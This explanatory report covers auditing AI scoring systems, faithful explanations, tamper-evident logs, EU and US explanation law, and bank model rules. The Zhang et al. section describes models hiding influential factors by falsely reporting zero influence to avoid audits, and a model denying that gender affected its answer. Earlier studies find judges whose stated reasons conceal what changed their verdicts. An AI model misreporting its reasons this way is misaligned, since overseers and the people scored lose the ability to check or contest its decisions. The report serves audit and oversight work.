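An auditor can test whether a stated reason affected the score by changing the evidence for it in the transcript and running the grader again. If the grader deducted points because the agent interrupted the caller, the auditor deletes the interruption. If it deducted 8 points for a missing disclosure, the auditor adds the disclosure. If the grader still deducts the 8 points, the missing disclosure probably wasn't the reason.

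The test can mislead if the agent interrupted the caller twice and either interruption alone was enough for the deduction. Deleting one would then leave the score unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that that interruption didn't matter. Testing every combination of deletions, as a full SHAP calculation does, would reveal this but requires many more runs.

The auditor can also change details in a transcript that shouldn't affect the score. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the software company Observe.AI altered 3,000 real call transcripts by, for example, changing the agent's name, making the agent sound more formal, or adding information about past performance. These changes flipped an average of 5.4 to 13.0 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on which of 18 models did the scoring. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4 percent. Some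 verdicts might have flipped on a second run even without these changes. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly, and the more accurate models weren't consistently fairer.

Written reasons rarely mention such influences. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models which of two texts was better and why. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. For answers to factual questions, the swap changed 30 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts, but none of its reasons mentioned the dates. For creative writing, it changed 71 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, and again none of the reasons mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46 percent of its reasons on the factual questions, but the swap still changed 37 percent of its verdicts. All six models are now old, so these rates may not apply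 to current graders.

A deduction can be correct even if the model's stated reason for it is unfaithful. If the recording confirms that the agent never checked the caller's identity, the rule justifies the 10-point deduction, whatever led the model to make it. Faithfulness matters more for criteria such as empathy, where a recording can't prove the score right or wrong and the agent must rely mostly on the model's reasons to understand it. It also matters for fairness between agents. If a name influences the verdicts, some agents may lose points for faults that the model doesn't penalise in others, even if every listed deduction is correct.

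### Scoring a model's account of its reasons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, turn the removal test into a score. The model answers a question and rates how much each part of the input, or factor, influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor then replaces each factor several times and measures how often the answer changes. The counterfactual Brier score is minus the sum of the squared gaps:

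score = −Σ (claimed influence − measured influence)²

Suppose the grader's output lists an influence of 0.9 for the agent's wording and 0.1 for the agent's name. The auditor replaces each one ten times, and the verdict changes five times when the wording is replaced and four times when the name is replaced. The measured influences are 0.5 and 0.4, so the gaps are 0.4 and −0.3. The score is −(0.16 + 0.09) = −0.25, where a perfect match would score 0. Zhang and colleagues also report a normalised score, calculated by dividing this score by the number of factors and adding 1, which gives 0.875 here.

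Ten replacements give only an estimate of a factor's true influence, so even an honest claim usually loses a little of its score. If the auditor tests every factor, the average loss from this random error is the same for every claim, so honest claims get the best expected score.

If an auditor can't test every factor and tests only those the model rates as important, the model can avoid tests by rating every factor as unimportant. Suppose the true influences are 0.5 and 0.4, and the auditor can test only one factor, with ten replacements. The table shows the average penalty, so lower is better for the model.

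| How the auditor chooses the factor | Honest claims (0.5, 0.4) | Claims of zero for both |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the claims | 0.025 | 0 |
| At random | 0.025 | 0.230 |
| At random 10% of the time, otherwise by the claims | 0.025 | 0.023 |

If the auditor chooses which factors to test based on the model's claims, a model that claims zero influence for both factors leaves the auditor nothing to test and loses no points. Choosing factors at random removes this advantage. Adding a bonus for each factor that the model reports and the auditor tests creates the opposite problem, because the model can gain by claiming influence for factors that had none.

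Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing some tests without regard to the claims. They found that reserving 10 percent of the budget for such tests made honesty better than claiming zero for everything in almost all of their cases. The example above needs slightly more, 11 percent. With three replacements per factor, their usual number, it would need 29 percent, because honest claims then lose more to random error.

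A simulated agent that always maximised its expected score behaved as the theory predicts. When its claims determined which factors were audited, it falsely reported zero influence for 36.9 percent of factors. It was always honest under random audits, and honest about 98 percent of the time with the 10 percent reserve. Five language models chose almost as predictably when the researchers showed them the expected reward for each report, but adapted much less without those figures. Current graders therefore probably don't hide reasons to avoid audits, but training that rewarded high explanation scores might teach them to.

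The researchers also measured how accurate the models' ordinary claims were. The table shows normalised scores on maths problems (GSM8K), questions about several paragraphs of text (HotpotQA), questions designed to reveal social bias (BBQ), and yes-or-no questions with supporting facts (StrategyQA).

| Model | GSM8K | HotpotQA | BBQ | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.962 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.306 |
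| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.965 | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.974 | 0.857 | 0.748 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.971 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.954 | 0.754 | 0.702 | 0.463 |

For comparison, a model that gave every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because no gap could exceed 0.5. All five models did worse than that on average on the bias questions, and four did worse on StrategyQA. Their figures were accurate mainly on maths problems, where it is fairly clear which numbers matter.

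One of the bias questions described two candidates for an engineering job. Helen had done badly on the maths questions and John had done well. Asked who was good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and wrote that neither gender nor qualifications had influenced its answer, but changing either one changed the answer. An auditor who tested only the reasons the model gave would not have tested gender. At the call centre, some tests should also cover things the grader doesn't mention, such as the agent's name.

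A low score doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied that a text didn't contain the answer and said that only one of its ten paragraphs had mattered, but the reply changed when the auditor altered any of them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as mistaken introspection. Some of the changes may also have been only in wording, because the software counted any reply that wasn't an exact match as a change.

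### Confidence values that nobody measured

The confidence value that sometimes accompanies a grader's reasons can be mistaken for a test result. Azad and colleagues disclose, unusually, that of the 1,050 written reasons they compiled in their study of the road-sign manual, 895 were reconstructed for grades that already existed, so those reasons may justify the grades but can't have caused them.

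Each reason has a confidence value that depends on its type:

| Type of reason | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Explicit note from the grading | 0.90 |
| Reconstruction, full marks | 0.88 |
| Repaired answer, reviewed by GPT-5.6 | 0.82 |
| Reconstruction, partial marks | 0.76 |

Azad and colleagues call these values "design constants" and state that they are not empirical probabilities. Every reconstruction for an answer with full marks gets 0.88, whether or not it is accurate. An auditor who saw only the number might mistake it for a calibrated probability.

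Two models also rated their confidence in the grading as a whole. GPT-5.6, which had done the grading, gave 82 percent, and Claude Fable 5 gave 85 percent, with a range of 78 to 90. Azad and colleagues explain that this range is the model's own judgement, not a statistical confidence interval. Fable 5 had written the answers being graded, so it wasn't an independent reviewer.

In the comparison between models, the relevance and concision component of the answer score was also fixed at 0.696 for every model, so it added about 2 points to each total without distinguishing between the models.

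Only a calibration test could show whether 0.88 is realistic. Azad and colleagues recommend that a second annotator, familiar with the manual, check a sample before anyone treats the individual grades as independently validated.

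## Logs that let a decision be reconstructed

An auditor can remove a piece of evidence and rerun the grader only if someone kept both. An audit log records inputs, versions, outputs and human actions, and it must be complete enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a single decision.

### What the log has to hold

Suppose that eight months after the call, the call centre agent disputes the score of 82. The caller had entered a PIN before the agent picked up, so a quality officer restored the 10 points for the identity check and raised the score to 92. But payroll had already used the 82, and the bank pays a bonus only for scores of 85 or more. To settle the dispute, an outsider needs eight things from the log.

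| Field | Entry for this call | What the auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Recording, transcript and keypad log | Whether the speech recogniser dropped a sentence |
| Versions | Speech recogniser, language model, checklist version 3 | Whether a PIN counted as an identity check that day |
| Settings | Prompt, temperature, random seed | Whether a different result on a rerun is due to chance |
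| Retrieved material | Account lookup: "new customer" | Whether the disclosure was compulsory |
| Output | Both deductions, their reasons, and the items passed | Whether the grader overlooked other faults |
| Threshold | 85 for the bonus | Why 82 cost the agent money |
| Human override | 10 points restored, with time and reason | Whether payroll used the score before or after the correction |
| Person responsible | The officer, and the manager who approved the checklist | Who can explain or reverse the decision |

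The log has to include what the software retrieved when it scored the call. This material is easy to lose because it usually sits in another system. If the log holds only the caller's account number, an auditor who opens the account later will find someone who has been a customer for eight months and may conclude that the 8-point deduction was wrong.

A log that omits overrides can mislead an auditor about the model as well as the call. If the officer changes the model's score from 82 to 92 and the log keeps only the 92, anyone who later measures the model's accuracy from the log will count the 92 as the model's score. Each mistake the officers correct this way makes the model look more accurate than it is.

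The version field should record more than a product name. *Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to trace a prediction back to the exact model, identified by its hash, and to the training run, data split and data preparation steps behind it. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't compute its hash and has to log whatever version name the vendor reports. Even organisations that train their own models can lose track of these details. Amsterdam, for example, could not reproduce the data split used for its welfare model.

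Muhammad and colleagues propose software that blocks a model's release unless its traceability and explainability each reach the minimum required for its level of risk. The summary score uses the lower of the two ratings, so good explanations can't make up for missing records.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A complete log is weak evidence if the bank can edit it without being detected. A hash chain makes edits visible by giving each entry a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

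The example below uses a toy rule that readers can check by hand. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the score in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 500.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model scores the call 82 | 7 × 500 + 82 = 3,582 | 582 |
| 2 | Officer raises the score to 92 | 7 × 582 + 92 = 4,166 | 166 |
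| 3 | Model scores the next call 67 | 7 × 166 + 67 = 1,229 | 229 |

Suppose someone changes the 82 to 89 to make the model's mistake look smaller. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 589 for entry 1, but the log has 582. If the forger also replaces that fingerprint with 589, entry 2 should have 215 but still has 166. If the forger corrects that too, entry 3 should have 572 but still has 229. To hide one change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

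The toy rule is useless for real security because changing 82 to 1,082 would leave the fingerprint at 582. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into a 256-bit number and is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same number.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small open-source program that works this way. It computes each entry's fingerprint by applying SHA-256 to the entry plus the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous fingerprint. A checking function repeats all the calculations and reports the position of the first mismatch.

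### What an intact chain leaves open

The chain doesn't show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the speech recogniser left the identity check out of the transcript, the chain will protect the faulty transcript as well as a correct one.

Checking the fingerprints also can't show that the log is complete, because a call that never entered the log has no fingerprint. An auditor can look for missing calls by comparing the number of entries with a count from another source, such as the phone company's bill.

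Replaying the chain also doesn't reveal deletions from the end. Removing entry 3 from the example leaves two entries that still match, whereas removing entry 2 breaks the chain, because entry 3 should then have the fingerprint 141. An auditor can detect that the newest entries are missing only by knowing from another source where the chain should end. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the trail is subject to this condition.

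The bank could also change 82 to 89 and recompute the whole chain. The new fingerprints, 589, 215 and 572, would be consistent with one another, so only someone who already held the old final fingerprint, 229, could tell that the log had changed. To allay suspicion that it has done this, the bank can send its latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using external timestamping services. The outside party learns nothing about the calls from the fingerprint, and the bank can then rewrite at most one day's entries unnoticed.

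A digitally signed log still needs an outside copy. Nian and colleagues rank log protection from 0 to 3: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, hash-chained entries, and signed entries. A signature lets a third party check the record without relying on the system that produced it, but if the bank holds the signing key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether someone changed it before it was signed.

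### Five conditions for auditing an agent

AI agents are harder to log because they take many steps and can change things outside the conversation. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, sets out five conditions ("dimensions") that an agent's record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. It treats all five as necessary because each can fail while the others hold, as the call centre examples show.

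| Dimension | Auditor's question | A failure at the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists the account lookup but not the answer |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The grader ran twice, giving 92 and then 82, and the log has only the second run |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | No field states whether the customer was new |
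| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the software but not the manager who approved the checklist |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Staff can edit old entries without leaving a trace |

Each dimension has its own measures. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Another is fidelity, the average share of necessary fields recorded for each logged action. Suppose scoring a call takes five actions, each with five necessary fields, and the log records only two of those fields, the action's name and time. The log covers 100 percent of the actions, but its fidelity is 40 percent. A company could truthfully advertise "every action logged" even though its log lacks most of the information needed to reconstruct a decision.

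Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable only if it reaches a minimum on every main measure, so an excellent result on one can't offset a failure on another. They give no guidance on where to set the minimums, which they expect to vary with the risk and the rules that apply. Their framework covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", so it doesn't cover a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer.

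### Detect, enforce, recover

Nian and colleagues divide the methods for meeting these conditions into three classes and test one tool from each. Detection inspects code before anyone uses the system, so it can find missing safeguards but can't observe how the system behaves. Enforcement checks each action as it happens and can create protected records as it does so. Recovery works afterwards with whatever evidence survives.

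The detection program reads an agent's source code without running it and follows text from the language model into the tools the model controls. In six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. In 64 percent of the cases, a tool accepted the model's input without checking it.

These are security problems, not direct measurements of auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that the two are connected, because a tool with unchecked inputs can't produce a trustworthy record of actions. This is plausible, but the count of 617 needs some caution, because only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, it reported 680 problems and automatically dismissed 615 as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected OpenClaw's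 deliberate design for plug-ins. Of the remaining 65, it confirmed 31 and left 34 for people to review.

The enforcement tool, Aegis, intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. It extracts the text, checks it for signs of risk, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It records each call and decision in a signed hash chain. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of 1,000 calls.

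Aegis stopped all 48 attacks, but even if they were a random sample, a tool that misses up to about 6 percent of attacks could produce the same result. The attacks were a selected set, so attackers who study Aegis may succeed more often. For auditing, the records matter more than the blocking, and they identify the component that acted but not always the chain of people and agents that led to the action.

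In tests on teams of four to six agents, the researchers' hidden text signals identified the right agent for 82 to 87 percent of the tokens, far more than in the harder test with all identifying labels removed. Even correctly identifying the agent can't repair a tampered record or fill in a field that nobody recorded.

Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case. They tested each tool separately and never ran a complete audit of one working system. Their results show that the tools can work individually, but do not yet show that an auditor could combine them to reach a verdict.

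### Approvals as part of the record

Ojewale and colleagues start from the history of the model rather than the actions of an agent. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompts and settings it used, who approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies, this information is spread across configuration files, experiment records and emails.

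They propose a single chronological trail that gives human decisions the same standing as technical events. When a manager approves a dataset, waives a control or attests that a licence is in order, the trail records the person, the reason and the versions concerned. Every entry has the same short list of fields, including the time, the actor, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Regulators in a particular sector could then add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment, and software could check whether they were followed.

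Nian and colleagues point out that this trail follows the life of a model, from training to monitoring, and doesn't cover an agent's tool calls, retries or delegated tasks. At the call centre, the trail would show who approved version 3 of the checklist and when it went live, while the kind of record they want would show what the grader did with this call. An auditor needs both, with the same version identifiers in each to connect them.

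Ojewale and colleagues also address records split among several companies. A vendor can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as a version number and a hash, and keep the rest confidential. The bank's auditor can then confirm that the two logs refer to the same model. Their program is only a demonstration, though, and they don't report its overhead or whether real auditors find it useful.

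In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. The paper is more specific than the other two about who should do what. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Organisations that deploy the agent should protect the logs and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating system has to keep their records consistent.

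Bengio and colleagues also report that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This is a fair description of the trend, but the EU's rules don't yet require all of that.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after its release, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention tamper evidence.

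Article 12 lists minimum log fields for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but the Act has no such list for any other kind of system, including call scoring. The biometric logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to record the model version or the threshold for a match. They also don't have to include the input from searches that found no match, so an auditor could use the minimum log to study false matches but not missed ones.

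Under the Act, providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also keep logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A financial institution that is itself the provider keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

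Keeping logs for six months would not have helped the agent who complained after eight. A bank that pays bonuses once a year could hardly call six months appropriate to the purpose, but the Act leaves the initial judgement to the bank. These articles also cover logs but not old models, so a deployer could keep every required log and still be unable to rerun the decision.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but moved their starting dates:

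| High-risk systems | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating employees | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches call-scoring software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the logging requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many used for welfare screening, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For AI in products, the European Commission may limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where existing product law gives equal protection.

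Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement, but according to the July 2026 regulation, the standards for high-risk systems were behind schedule. The regulation directs the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. Without a standard for logging, each provider must decide which events are "relevant" under Article 12, and two call-scoring vendors could reasonably keep quite different records.

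In the meantime, engineers can use *Record keeping*, a guide to Article 12 that matches the article's purposes to tools many teams already use. For example, a log of individual predictions can reveal inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and version numbers for datasets let an investigator find the data used to build a model.

### Privacy, volume and reasons

The log that lets an agent contest a score also holds customers' account information and a detailed record of the agent's working day. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal content as possible, recording who reads the logs, and not using them as an excuse to monitor staff. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become targets for attackers.

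Hash chains can make deletion harder, because erasing a customer's details from an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to store the recording elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that the bank can delete the recording without disturbing the log. A fingerprint alone doesn't protect short pieces of information such as a date of birth. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so anyone could compute all their fingerprints and find the match. The bank can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the date before computing the fingerprint, and deleting that number along with the date.

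After the deletion, the chain still works, but the auditor can no longer check the score. Nian and colleagues concede that they haven't established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit. A bank could reasonably keep full recordings until the deadline for disputes has passed, and keep a small random sample for longer if the law allows it.

The volume of the log is a more manageable problem. A call centre that scores 10,000 calls a day on 20 criteria produces 200,000 verdicts a day, or about 36 million in six months. Nobody will read them all, so the auditor depends on software to search the log for anomalies, and that software needs testing too.

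Even a perfect log records what happened and in what order, but not why. Bengio and colleagues recommend saving the model's reasoning, but the reasons the model wrote may not be the ones that determined the score. Suppose the log shows that the bank changed the grader's prompt on Monday and that scores fell on Tuesday. The new prompt may be stricter, or a group of trainees may have started work on Tuesday. If the bank has kept the old prompt, the model and the recordings, the auditor can score Tuesday's calls again with the old prompt to check whether the new one lowered the scores.

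## What regulators, courts and outside reviewers are allowed to see

Even a complete log is useful only to people who are allowed to read it. At the call centre, the bank controls the recordings and its vendor controls the model, and either can claim that its part is confidential. European law gives people who are scored a right to some of this information, and regulators and courts a right to more. Reviewers outside government mostly see what the company agrees to show them.

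### A refused phone contract

The leading European judgment on explanations is the European Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. It arose after a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) to explain the logic of its scoring to CK. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score. D&B supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company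 had already done enough. CK then sued the city.

The Vienna court hearing this second case asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the bands within which different data get the same value. This is roughly what SCHUFA now publishes for its new score. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the other information.

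That list matters because a company could disclose a formula that it never used. A formula that also fits many other people's scores is more likely to be the real one. The Vienna court had reason to worry about this because the information D&B gave CK showed a very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. Suppose D&B had told her that three factors counted equally and that she had scored 80, 85 and 90. She could have confirmed that the average was 85, but she still wouldn't have known whether the operator had received that score.

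### What counts as an explanation

The European Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the system used. A company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

It also can't meet the duty by handing over an algorithm. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. People need the explanation to contest the decision, and most customers would struggle to do that with a page of coefficients.

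For a credit profile, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, D&B might say that CK would have passed the credit check with two more years at the same address. That explanation is easy to understand, and a regulator with access to the system can test it by changing the address history and recalculating the score.

The word "actually" also means that if D&B told CK one result and produced another for the operator, it has to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must receive enough material to verify the explanation herself. The Vienna court had warned that without verification the right would be useless, since any company could give false information.

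Much of the checking therefore falls to authorities and courts. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance, because the balance depends on the case.

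An authority that receives the disputed material could also compare it with what the company told the customer. The judgment requires the authority to decide on access, but does not require it to recalculate the score.

### SCHUFA's 85.96 percent

In a German case, an authority with strong powers didn't test the explanation it was given. According to PPC Land, a news site that covers marketing and data protection, a consumer applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for the applicant.

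The score came from a scorecard that SCHUFA had made for TeamBank alone, using the bank's own default records. The loan product attracted riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans, and this scorecard gave harsher results than SCHUFA's standard one for banks. A consumer who knew only the general method could not have worked this out.

When the consumer asked for reasons, SCHUFA sent its standard list of data types and referred to its website. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who supervises SCHUFA, found this sufficient in June 2020. The commissioner accepted that disclosing the weights would harm SCHUFA's competitive position.

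That may be a reason to keep the weights from the public, but the commissioner could still have looked at them. Under the GDPR, every supervisory authority can obtain all the information it needs, and its staff must keep confidential information secret. The commissioner could have obtained the scorecard, entered the consumer's data and checked whether the result was 85.96, then changed one entry at a time to see which facts had lowered the score most. If the percentage was meant as a probability of repayment, the commissioner could also have checked TeamBank's records to see whether about 14 in every 100 borrowers with such scores defaulted. PPC Land mentions no test of this kind. The dispute was about how much SCHUFA had to disclose, and nobody seems to have established whether the score was right.

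On 19 November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled that the commissioner must act. SCHUFA has to identify the data it actually used, rank the factors by their influence on the score, and explain why they help predict default. It also has to state whether the neighbourhood affected the score, how changes in the data would alter it, and why 85.96 percent counted as high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. The judges saw no convincing reason for it to withhold the rest, since it had announced in April 2025 that it would publish the points for its new score.

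The commissioner can choose how to enforce the ruling, and the court permitted an appeal, including one directly to Germany's highest administrative court.

A ranked list of factors would help the consumer far more than the standard disclosure did. But a ranking can depend on the reference chosen, as the reason codes on a scorecard do, and the consumer can't recalculate it without the formula. Only the commissioner can check it. If the commissioner merely confirms that SCHUFA has sent a detailed letter, the explanation will be better but still untested. Testing it may also be harder now, more than seven years after the application, because it requires the 2018 scorecard and the data from that time.

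### Reasons under the AI Act and American law

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, although courts have extended this to credit scores on which lenders rely heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. When someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, people who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

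The article covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and the evaluation of employees, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The main duties for these systems don't start until December 2027.

The deployer, in this case the bank, has the duty to explain. It would have to tell the call centre agent what score the software proposed (82), which faults it listed and what the quality officer did with them. If the bank rents the software, it may know little more than this. Article 86 doesn't give the agent a right to the recording, the model or the test results.

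In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, whatever kind of model it used. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor lowered the score, so an applicant might learn that "length of residence" counted without learning how many years would have been enough.

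The American rule, like the European judgment, thus requires a true account but gives the recipient little way to check it. Even an honest lender may be unsure whether its account of a complex model's decision is true, because different SHAP tools can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### Bank rules that assume someone understands the model

Bank supervisors can demand far more than a list of reasons. Their rules on "model risk", the danger of losses from wrong or misused models, require banks to document and test their models. In a September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of these rules from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability.

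Most of the rules on banks' models imply that a model must be explainable, because they require work that nobody can do properly on a model that no one can explain. A bank's directors are typically expected to understand a model well enough to challenge it. The documentation has to set out the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Validators who had no part in building the model have to judge whether its design is sound.

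The main American document in the review dates from 2011, and the guidance now in force is the Federal Reserve's revised version from 2026.

Banks have trouble meeting such rules when they use complex models. A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers, so nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular inputs. Some models update themselves as new data arrive, and it is unclear which updates require the bank to validate the model again. Many models also belong to outside vendors, who may refuse to explain them. In a British survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. In such cases, Japan's guidance accepts validation based on the best information available, while the United Arab Emirates' central bank says that a bank should treat a vendor's model as unfit for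 purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

Riskier models also face stricter rules, and complexity raises a model's risk rating, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators could let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would accept other safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some by third parties. People would monitor its outputs, and automatic "circuit breakers" would stop it in extreme situations. For important uses, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

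One proposal is a stricter output floor for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The floor prevents a model's result from falling too far below that of a standard formula. Suppose the standard formula puts a bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital, at €100 billion, while the bank's own model puts them at €60 billion. With Basel III's full floor of 72.5 percent, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion. A floor of 85 percent for models that are hard to explain would raise this to €85 billion.

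A floor limits the damage from one error, holding too little capital, even if nobody understands the model. It doesn't help a customer like CK, who needs to know whether refusing her was a mistake. Stability tests wouldn't tell her either, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The most useful part of the proposal is therefore the demand for proof of better performance, provided someone other than the bank can check the results.

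### Four levels of access

What an outsider can establish depends on the material within reach. The table compares four levels of access to a scoring system.

| Access | What a reviewer can do | What the reviewer can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published explanation | Check the sum and compare the listed facts with the person's data | Whether the explanation describes the system that produced the score |
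| Queries | Change an input, compare groups, measure calibration | What the company knows about past errors; whether customers get the same model |
| Internal records | Reconstruct decisions, read test results and complaints | Anything the company failed to record or notice |
| Full model | Repeat a calculation exactly and test it without the company's help | How people used the scores; whether this is the model in use |

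CK had only an explanation. The Hessian commissioner could have demanded everything in the table but also accepted just an explanation. A reviewer can therefore be entitled to see much more than it actually examines.

Reviewers can learn a lot from queries relative to the resources required, as Brom and Weigang's audit of Jev showed, but they see only what the vendor's system returns. A vendor might also recognise a reviewer's queries and answer them with a better model than customers get.

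An auditor with full access to a model may still need the company's records. They could run a full copy of the call grader on thousands of transcripts and still not know that agents had been complaining about missing sentences since March, because the complaints are in the bank's records. Those records may also contain an accuracy figure of 95 percent, which the auditor can't confirm without running the model.

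Internal records also depend on what the company notices. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A reviewer who read every internal report during those months could also have missed it.

### How withheld evidence changed a review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the dangers of the company's own models in words, which outsiders have the same difficulty checking as they do a score. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

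METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

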